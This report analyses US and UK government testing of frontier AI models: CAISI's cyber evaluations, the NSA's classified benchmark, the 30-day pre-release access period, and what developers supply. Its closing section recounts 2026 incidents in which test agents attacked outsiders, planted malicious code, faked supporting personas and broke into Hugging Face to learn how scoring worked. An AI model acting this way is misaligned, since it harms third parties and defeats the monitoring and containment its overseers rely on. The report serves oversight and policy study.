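The assessment's results also depended heavily on the choice of test. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24% (GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the July assessment, and UK AISI and CAISI did not explain the change). Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3 nevertheless completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. An agent can get through a weakly defended network with stolen passwords and known flaws, without building a browser exploit.

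A comparison of GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that CAISI's other tests can also miss differences between models. CAISI judged the two to have similar hacking ability based on puzzles and exploit tasks, but on the cyber range The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and GLM-5.2 completed 11. Both averages come from few runs, so the gap might shrink with more testing, but GLM-5.2 may be weaker at the long search through a network that a range requires.

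No public evidence shows that CAISI has built its own range or tested an American model on one at a national laboratory. The agreements permit classified testing and TRAINS plans joint exercises, so such tests may have taken place in secret, or they may never have happened. The published record shows that CAISI can obtain the right versions of the models and run large sets of separate tasks. Its only published evidence on multi-step attacks comes from a range that belongs to Britain.

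### The halt in publication

In June 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, responded on 26 June with a letter about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He noted that the reported instruction came soon after Executive Order 14409, which assigned the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified benchmark.

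Budd supported the NSA's role and did not object to secrecy in principle. He asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the other agencies and to allow publication "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help later researchers and the private organisations that build tests, and that they help American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models, as CAISI's work on DeepSeek had.

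The halt was not complete at first. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July but includes a stock market value from 17 July, so CAISI must have finished it well after the reported order. The Kimi K3 assessment followed on 23 July, with an update on 12 August. Both models are Chinese, and the Action Plan specifically directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models in public. The order may have covered only American models, or officials may have made exceptions. By 8 November, the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August.

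Testing may have continued after CAISI stopped publishing results. Developers and officials can still receive results in private, and a detailed public account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker. But outsiders can no longer check CAISI's methods or find out whether it has started to use cyber ranges.

### Money, leadership and the White House

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. The money has to cover work on biology, chemistry, hacking and the evaluation of Chinese models. A new cyber range takes months of expert work and would compete with those tasks for funding. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

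The centre has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, the former Energy Department official Chris Fall, resigned three months later, which MeriTalk counted as the second change of leadership in that time. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Commerce Department gave no reason for Fall's departure and promised to name a new director "in the coming weeks", Quartz (2026) reported in July. Raman was still acting head in early November.

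White House officials had meanwhile become more involved. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that Lutnick invited two of them to help manage CAISI in about April. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, said that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

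Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress test findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, sees a wider effort to treat model safety as a national security issue, which requires secrecy and crowds out consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

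Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. This reason for moving them is plausible, because test results are of little use if they arrive too late for the people deciding how to respond.

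The order of events gives the critics some support. Lutnick's invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross came about two months before the reported order to stop publishing, and Budd addressed his letter to both men. There is no public evidence that anyone altered a finding. Based on what is known so far, the move could help the government act on CAISI's results, but it could also make those results harder for anyone else to check.

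In late November, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, took temporary charge of the White House cyber office, according to a Russian report relaying Axios (Vedomosti, *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности*, 2026). He will run it until the Senate votes on Trump's nominee, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Clayton also leads the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump formed in October to coordinate federal work on AI. It is unclear whether the CAISI officials who were to report to Cairncross now report to Clayton.

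In the accord they signed with Trump in September, developers also agreed to work with independent auditors. After a meeting with officials, they promised to hire the auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, told the Associated Press that such arrangements leave the purpose of government testing unclear. A White House working group under Clayton has 120 days, until around the end of January 2027, to recommend what the federal government's role in overseeing AI should be.

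## The NSA's classified benchmark and the 30-day access period

Unreleased American models can reach government testers through CAISI's agreements. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a second route that concerns only hacking ability and gave the NSA the main role in it. A model that passes the NSA's classified threshold is a "covered frontier model", and its developer may let the government use it for up to 30 days before other organisations receive it.

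### What Section 3 provides

Section 3 of the text the White House published assigns two tasks to the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA). The departments had 60 days, until 1 August, to complete them, and had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the Commerce Department.

Paragraph (a) requires the three departments to develop a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting others in the Defense Department, the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and others. Read literally, the phrase refers to choosing the threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official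 says* takes it to include deciding which models exceed it, which makes sense because the order assigns that decision to nobody else. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no guarantee of learning how its model performed.

Paragraph (b) covers a voluntary framework, which the departments design together with developers. It lets a developer do three things:

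1. Ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer gives a model to the government on 1 March, the partners on 31 March and the public on 15 May, the government has it 30 days before the partners and 75 days before the public. The order sets no length for the partners' stage and no minimum for the government's, so a developer could also comply by giving the government three days. Press accounts often leave out the partners' stage. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official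 wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, for example, describes testing for up to 30 days before a model's "wider release".

The order contains no criteria for choosing partners. Early access is valuable because a hospital group or software company can use the model to find its own weaknesses before attackers do. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies it is in conflict with, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

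Under paragraph (c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. Just Security, an online legal journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. Paragraph (c) does not limit the powers officials have under other laws, such as export controls.

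### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May, but rejected it hours before the ceremony. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the two texts and found two notable differences, both in Section 3. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14. It also had the departments consult the director of NIST, whereas the signed order has them go through the Commerce Secretary. Tom's Hardware reports that a still earlier draft would have made the process mandatory.

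Trump said he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, his former "AI czar", had reportedly led the opposition to the May draft. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Sacks calls the shorter access period a "game changer" because it lets developers take part without delaying new models.

Sacks's argument is weaker than it appears, because both figures are upper limits in a voluntary scheme. A developer worried about delay could have offered 14 days under the May draft. But a published maximum easily becomes what officials expect, and a company would find it harder to bargain down from 90 days than from 30. The change also cut the maximum time available to testers by two-thirds. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the two versions were otherwise "substantially the same"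 and concluded that Sacks had won this point but lost the larger dispute.

### A label that developers cannot decline

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that only half of the arrangement is voluntary, since developers can decline the program but not the label. The NSA applies the label using a classified test that the developer can neither see nor contest.

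The order attaches no duty to the "covered frontier model" label. A developer whose model qualifies can refuse access and release the model the same day without breaking any rule in the order. The NSA also needs the developer's cooperation to run its benchmark before release, since it wouldn't otherwise have the model. The label may help a developer find customers, because Section 2 directs CISA to make it easier for federal agencies, local governments, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

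Koopman is right that a developer has little means of contesting the label. The order provides no appeal, and Section 5 rules out any right that a company could enforce against the government under the order. A developer that thought the label was wrong would need some other legal ground, and might not know enough about the test to make its case. A wrong label does the developer very little harm if it stays inside the government, but could do a great deal if customers or export officials treat it as a sign of danger.

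The opposite problem is that testing may miss a dangerous model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways this could happen: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order provides no new money and leaves the benchmark's resources unclear.

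### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the finished framework with a larger group of companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, also names Meta and Nvidia and reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Companies that were not invited had to rely on press reports for information about the framework.

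Outsiders know the framework's contents only from anonymous people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. The order's test is a classified threshold of hacking ability. It is unclear whether the framework's definition narrows that test or only describes it in unclassified terms for companies without security clearance.

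Officials encouraged the companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing late versions gives more accurate results but leaves the developer less time to act on them. Officials from several agencies would review the models, which would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, which would restrict a company's internal use of its new model for a month. Axios doesn't specify whose employees, and the sentence could equally describe a precaution against leaks by government staff, since the order requires protection against insider risk.

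The framework excludes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and states that it does not restrict them after release. The order makes no such exception. On the day companies learned of the exclusion, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice.

The exclusion makes little difference to the testing of Chinese models. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are very unlikely to send unreleased models to the NSA, and American testers can download the models after release, as CAISI has done. The exclusion matters more for American open-weight models. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add filters after a bad test result, but nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have copied. Testing before release is therefore most useful for open-weight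 models, which the framework omits. Some smaller developers also object on commercial grounds. They told Nolan that customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out its case. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government responded on 30 October by withholding all 30 relevant records, which total 60 pages. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Bot Mutiny is little known, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal and adds that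 it came despite a September agreement with the non-profit.

The government gave three grounds for withholding the framework: Exemption 1, which covers classified information; Exemption 3, which covers material that another statute keeps secret; and Exemption 5, which covers internal advice and legal discussions. The use of Exemption 1 is surprising because, in August, a White House official defended the secrecy to Axios by saying that the government need not broadcast something to everyone merely because it is unclassified. Either the official spoke imprecisely, or officials have since classified at least part of the framework, whose terms they had discussed with companies.

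### Participants and results up to December 2026

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an industry event in August that the agency was holding many conversations with developers. "We want access to all the models," he said. He did not name the companies or disclose whether any had provided an unreleased model. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on government computers or testing the security of classified networks. Kosiba's remark does not establish whether the 30-day programme had started.

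As of early December, no public account had reported a benchmark result, identified a model that the NSA had designated, or named a company that had given the government a model under the framework, so the NSA could have tested several models or none. The companies at the August meeting are the most likely participants, but agreeing to a voluntary process does not commit them to using it for any particular model.

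Foreign governments' role in the scheme is also uncertain. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear whether any could be trusted partners, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking in October whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with them. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its November release, so the framework has not ended British access to OpenAI's unreleased models. It is not public whether the British testers had to wait until the Americans had finished.

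The Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton may change the arrangement. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Under its charter, the group is to seek better ways to report and respond to AI incidents under existing legal powers. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the group is considering mandatory incident reporting and that Clayton says the government should be seen to require developers to address harms. Such a rule would apply after an incident and would not by itself require developers to submit models for testing.

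On 3 December, members of the force met the companies that had signed Trump's voluntary accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists dates for internal controls and board committee meetings, and the deadline for hiring auditors. None of these dates concerns the NSA's benchmark or the 30-day access period.

### Commerce and the intelligence agencies

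The order partly settled a dispute over who should test AI models. In May 2026, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* relayed a *Washington Post* report that the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies disagreed about this. Commerce had CAISI and its agreements with developers. The White House seemed to prefer the intelligence agencies, and people familiar with the draft expected the NSA to handle classified tests.

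The signed order leaves Commerce with a minor role. The three lead departments must consult it about the benchmark and the framework, but the order does not list it among those the NSA's director consults about the determination. The order mentions NIST but not CAISI. None of the leaders Trump named for the Super Intelligence Force is from Commerce.

One reason to involve the NSA is that it knows how foreign states break into networks and can use that knowledge in a classified test. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticizes the NSA's role but acknowledges that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A secret test also stays out of developers' training data, whereas the public puzzles CAISI has used can end up in it. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence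 Committee, said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that can hack. He wanted Commerce to take part as well.

Critics of the NSA's role want a tester that answers to the public. Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which would put civilians in charge of oversight, and argues that AI governance belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. The failed request for the framework supports her concern.

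The NSA also has its own uses for the models it assesses. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed three days after the order, directs defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum also directs the NSA, the Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence to help companies secure their data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing. An agency that wants a powerful model for its own operations may judge the model's release differently from one that only has to protect the public. The order calls for limits on how the government uses a model during the 30 days, but the framework that specifies whether those limits rule out intelligence work is unpublished.

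Existing arrangements would allow a workable division of labour between the NSA and CAISI. CAISI's agreements permit classified testing, and the NSA belongs to the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI chairs. The NSA could supply secret tests and expertise, while CAISI could deal with the companies and publish whatever is safe to release.

### Uneven access and the question of a defence range

Federal agencies' access to frontier models was haphazard before the order, as the case of Claude Mythos Preview showed in spring 2026. Anthropic had limited the model to around 40 organisations because of its hacking ability. The company was also in a dispute with the Defense Department, which wanted to use its models for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and moved to cut it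 off. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

Two sources told Axios that the NSA, which is part of that department, used Mythos Preview nevertheless. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* adds that CAISI also had the model, but CISA did not. CISA, which helps defend civilian networks, therefore lacked a tool for finding their weaknesses that the NSA already had. The order requires CISA to help hospitals and utilities get such models.

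None of these accounts establishes that the NSA or Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence command, tests frontier models on a cyber range. According to Defense One, officials told *The New York Times* that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This is evidence about the model's hacking ability, but the reports mention no range. Cyber Command's chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios that his staff check that a model does what they say, and the command is testing different levels of human oversight. He was describing how to prepare models for military use and named no facility.

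The classified benchmark could include a cyber range, because the order's phrase "benchmarking process" is broad enough to cover anything from a list of puzzles to a copy of a military network.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on use by foreigners. In practice, the whole public lost access. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) puts the shutdown at nineteen days. Parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access to Mythos 5. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider this suspension alongside the order's voluntary approach and ask how it affects companies' willingness to comply.

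Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The company said it had planned an open launch but limited the release at the government's request. By 8 July, the administration had approved a broad launch. The limited release resembled the partners' stage in Section 3, although the framework did not yet exist.

Critics with different politics saw a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that events had confirmed its prediction of an involuntary preapproval regime. In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he sees the export controls as an implicit threat to every other developer. Saif Khan,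 a former Biden adviser, complained of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models, according to PYMNTS.

The evidence for this view is substantial but incomplete. The government stopped one company's product and got another company to limit a launch. Section 3(c) left the government's export powers untouched, so a developer that declines to give 30 days of access has reason to wonder whether the government might use them. But OpenAI did not say that it feared export controls, and companies can have their own reasons for a cautious release. Both cases also came before officials had finished the framework. Clear rules could make such interventions rarer, though only for companies that know the rules. No public case shows what happens to a developer that declines access under the finished framework.

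### Who checks the NSA's benchmark

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Liu argues that without outside validation, nobody with the right expertise can catch mistakes.

This is broadly correct, but the order assigns three departments to develop the benchmark together, and the director must consult CISA and the White House before making a determination. Any of those consulted could object. However, none of them is independent of the administration, and their objections would probably remain secret.

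The secrecy of the NSA's benchmark matters more than the agency's double role in building and applying it. UK AISI also builds and applies its own tests, and CAISI selects and scores its benchmarks, but both have published methods and results. AISI disclosed the router fault in Zero Energy, so outsiders could adjust their view of the scores. A similar fault in the NSA's benchmark could put a dangerous model below the threshold or a harmless one above it, and outsiders would not find out.

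Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which contractors run for the government, as third-party assessors. Her examples are a MITRE security centre, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and they do not need money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services.

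These centres would be independent of AI companies but much less independent of the Defense Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes them as dependent on federal support and bound to their sponsoring agency by a long-term strategic relationship. The service notes that people presume this relationship helps the centres give objective advice. The relationship could also make a centre reluctant to contradict its main customer, and the NSA is part of the department that would appoint the assessors. Liu counts the centres' existing defence contracts as an advantage because they would keep the cost manageable, but those contracts also weaken the claim to outside validation.

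The proposal would still improve on the present arrangement, because a second technical team could find a broken test or a badly chosen threshold even if it rarely challenged policy. The team could audit the benchmark before any model arrives, but assessing each model would use up part of the 30 days. Liu accepts that an extra assessor takes time and resources.

Greater openness would help with problems an FFRDC can't fix. De Mooy suggests publishing the threshold while keeping the tests classified. Export rules have long published thresholds of this kind, such as encryption key lengths and processor speeds. A developer could then predict whether its model qualifies, which would answer part of Koopman's objection. Hacking ability is harder to express as a number than key length, so the government would probably also have to publish a simpler test that companies could run themselves. Liu wants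 NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for choosing trusted partners based on what each organisation does. This would be easier than publishing a threshold, because explaining why a power company qualifies need not reveal how the NSA tests a model.

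## What developers hand over, where the model runs and how it is contained

Official announcements only outline what a developer hands over for testing, so outsiders have to piece together the rest from test reports and press accounts. The five main questions are which version of the model the testers get, how they access it, what else comes with it, who may see and publish the findings, and who can end the access. In the table, "documented" means that an agency or developer has stated the answer publicly, "reported" means that only the press has, and "unknown" means that no public source settles the question.

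| Question | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Which version? | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed (documented) | Unreleased models, and models with misuse filters off (documented) |
| How do testers reach it? | Agreements allow classified sites (documented); whether CAISI has used one (unknown) | Agents work from AISI's own machines (documented); where the model runs (unknown) |
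| What comes with it? | Non-public settings and security information (reported); extras for hacking tests (unknown) | Details of safeguards, for tests of those safeguards (documented); developers' own hacking results (unknown) |
| Who sees and publishes the findings? | Other agencies may take part (documented); White House order to stop publishing (reported); developers' rights (unknown) | AISI publishes results (documented); developers' right to review or block them (unknown) |
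| Who can end access? | Participation is voluntary (documented); terms of withdrawal (unknown) | Anthropic withheld one model in September 2026 (reported); terms of withdrawal (unknown) |

### The version and the route to it

According to NIST, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, so CAISI may sometimes get the ordinary version. A developer can also reduce safeguards without removing them all. If it switches off its classifiers for one tester, the model may still refuse a request because it was trained to.

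In 2025, OpenAI gave UK AISI "helpful-only" variants of its models, which lack certain guardrails, to test OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. It is unknown whether AISI gets such variants for range tests. The classifiers were off in AISI's July 2026 range tests, but AISI says the models had alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends. Refusals may therefore still have lowered some scores.

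A version with reduced safeguards can also be a commercial product. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which only approved organisations can use, are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Testers may also get unfinished models. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes Anthropic giving both bodies access to models at various stages of development.

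Much less is public about where the models run. A tester could send commands to the developer's servers over the internet, use a copy in a government cloud or on a classified network, or receive the model's weights (its parameters) and run it independently. CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments, but NIST doesn't say whose computers would hold the model. For the NSA's 30-day programme, the only accounts of this are anonymous, and they describe high-security environments with detailed access logs.

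In Britain, the agent's tools run on virtual machines inside AISI's research environment, but the model directing them may run elsewhere. AISI says that, as a trusted testing partner, it can disable the developers' filters. This would make sense if the models ran on the developers' servers and AISI had special permissions there, though that is an inference. No public evidence shows that either institute has held the weights of an unreleased closed model.

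### What comes with the model

The most detailed list of what developers supply beyond the model itself comes from the biological tests. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and the chain of thought (written reasoning) of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off selected protections so testers could examine the others separately. AISI confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied non-public tooling and details of their safeguards. NIST credits the joint British and American work with specific security improvements at both companies.

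These were robustness tests. A range test needs different material, because knowing how a filter works is of little use when the filter is off. The model's reasoning is more useful, since it can show why an agent got stuck or whether it had identified an action as against the rules. AISI has described the reasoning of several models in its published results, so it must receive that reasoning in some form. It is unclear whether AISI gets the full text or the developer's summary, which could omit details that testers need.

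Testers would also benefit from seeing the developer's own results. If a developer's agent had completed a similar range and the government's agent had not, the testers would know to check their own software before concluding that the model was weak. There is no public information on whether developers routinely share such results before a range test.

### Publication and the power to withdraw

AISI still publishes its range results, but CAISI has stopped publishing. It is not known in either country whether a developer can review a report, ask for cuts or delay its release.

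Private evaluators have begun to disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which evaluators answer questions about both. METR has disclosed that its access to non-public models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers. A government institute doesn't need free computing but does need access, so it has some of the same incentive. It could publish an AEF-1 disclosure without revealing anything about its tests.

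Developers can end access by not offering the next model. Mythos 5.1 launched on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only, and Anthropic did not give it to UK AISI for testing before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the *Financial Times*. British officials reportedly worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* adds that only selected US organisations could use the model at the time, and that a review after launch can still find problems but comes too late to change the safeguards before release.

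AISI could still test Fable 5.1, like any other customer. Because Fable is the same model with stricter safeguards, a success on a range would be informative, but a failure might only show that the safeguards worked. OpenAI gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra later in the autumn, so not all American developers have shut the institute out.

The US government can also end foreigners' access, as its export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed in June 2026. British testing of American models therefore depends on both the developer and the US government, neither of which Britain controls. The US government has more ways to put pressure on a developer, including procurement and export controls, but neither country has a law requiring companies to keep supplying models for testing.

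### Theft on one side, exposure on the other

A developer that lets outsiders use an unreleased model risks losing it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out this risk in detail for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The paper draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. It covers only private evaluators and independent researchers, and explicitly excludes government regulators and law enforcement. Its analysis is still useful for government testing because a thief can exploit a password or a copied file the same way wherever it is kept.

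The paper uses three levels of access:

- With black-box access, the evaluator sends requests to the model and sees the answers.
- With grey-box access, the evaluator also gets some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or may train the model further.
- With white-box access, the evaluator can examine everything, including the weights and training data.

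Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each kind of access adds to different risks. They rate the risk of theft as medium when an evaluator can only send requests, because someone could collect enough answers to train an imitation (distillation). The risk is high when the evaluator can read the weights, since those can be copied exactly. Permission to change the weights is the most dangerous overall. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after a test make every other risk worse.

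The ratings are expert judgements, which the paper calls indicative, and most of its examples come from settings other than evaluations. Meta's LLaMA is one example that fits well. Meta gave the model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the complete weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Google supported the project, and as a developer it has an interest in how much access evaluators get. Even so, the paper argues for wider access with better protection.

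A range test needs only black-box access to a model with reduced safeguards, because an agent can be run without access to the weights. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers therefore faces less risk of theft than one that hands it over. A leaked password could still do serious damage, because the thief could use a version that refuses less.

That arrangement has a drawback for the government, because everything the agent sees on the range goes to the developer's servers as input, including machine names, file contents and planted clues. The developer could learn how the range works, and if logs of this input ever reached its training data, later models would have an unfair advantage. This problem is manageable for a range like The Last Ones, but it could rule out testing on a range copied from a military network or based on secret knowledge of foreign hackers.

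Moving the model onto a classified network protects the range but puts the weights on government computers. Some protections that RUSI's experts suggest also conflict with government secrecy. For example, they recommend that developers review evaluators' requests for suspicious patterns, which would show the developer exactly what the government was testing. A partial answer is a secure enclave, hardware designed to hide data even from the computer's operators. CAISI's partnership with OpenMined addresses a related problem, but neither institute has announced a range test that keeps both the model and the range secret.

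### Containment failures in 2026

The RUSI paper concentrates on human error and on people who misuse access. It mentions misbehaving models as a separate category but mostly sets them aside. Within three months of its publication, a British public institute and two American developers each had to deal with agents that attacked outsiders during tests. These cases are likely to influence what developers ask of a government host, because a developer that switches off a model's filters for a tester relies on the tester's network to contain the model.

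The British case began as a routine comparison of an old range and a new one. AISI ran seven models, with open internet access, for a total of 122 attempts. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in ten runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

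Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions behind, and later agents found and used them.

AISI's test environment had an open internet connection by design, so the agents did not break out of it. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Errors in some prompts made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, but other agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed. AISI stopped everything within an hour of the alert, but the activity had started on 25 July and AISI was not monitoring the runs live. It has since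 promised live monitoring and tighter network controls, and plans an external review by METR.

In the larger OpenAI case, agents in one of the company's own hacking evaluations broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

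OpenAI then tightened its test environments, network access and permissions, and held back its largest planned training run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on internal use and major training runs and had not covered everything. In August, a significant number of tasks involving Astra, its next model, were still on hold until the company could move them to more secure systems. Better containment therefore takes time and computing power away from model development.

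Anthropic and an outside evaluation partner misunderstood each other. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* recounts that test machines were connected to the live internet while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. A malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

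A co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes in the TechRadar article that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 such cases between July and October. His own count is over 80, which nobody else has confirmed. About half of the cases reached an outside party, including an Australian government health portal and US State Department forms. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, and Anthropic took 72 days to notice that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

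AISI found its problem within days and described it in unusual detail, but it had left the internet connection open, so these cases do not show that public hosts are safer than private ones. The OpenAI case shows that a developer's familiarity with its own model does not guarantee containment, and the Anthropic case shows what can happen when two organisations share responsibility for one network. A range at a US national laboratory could involve the developer, CAISI, the laboratory's contractor and perhaps a cloud company. Before a run, they would need to agree in writing on who controls the internet connection and who checks it.

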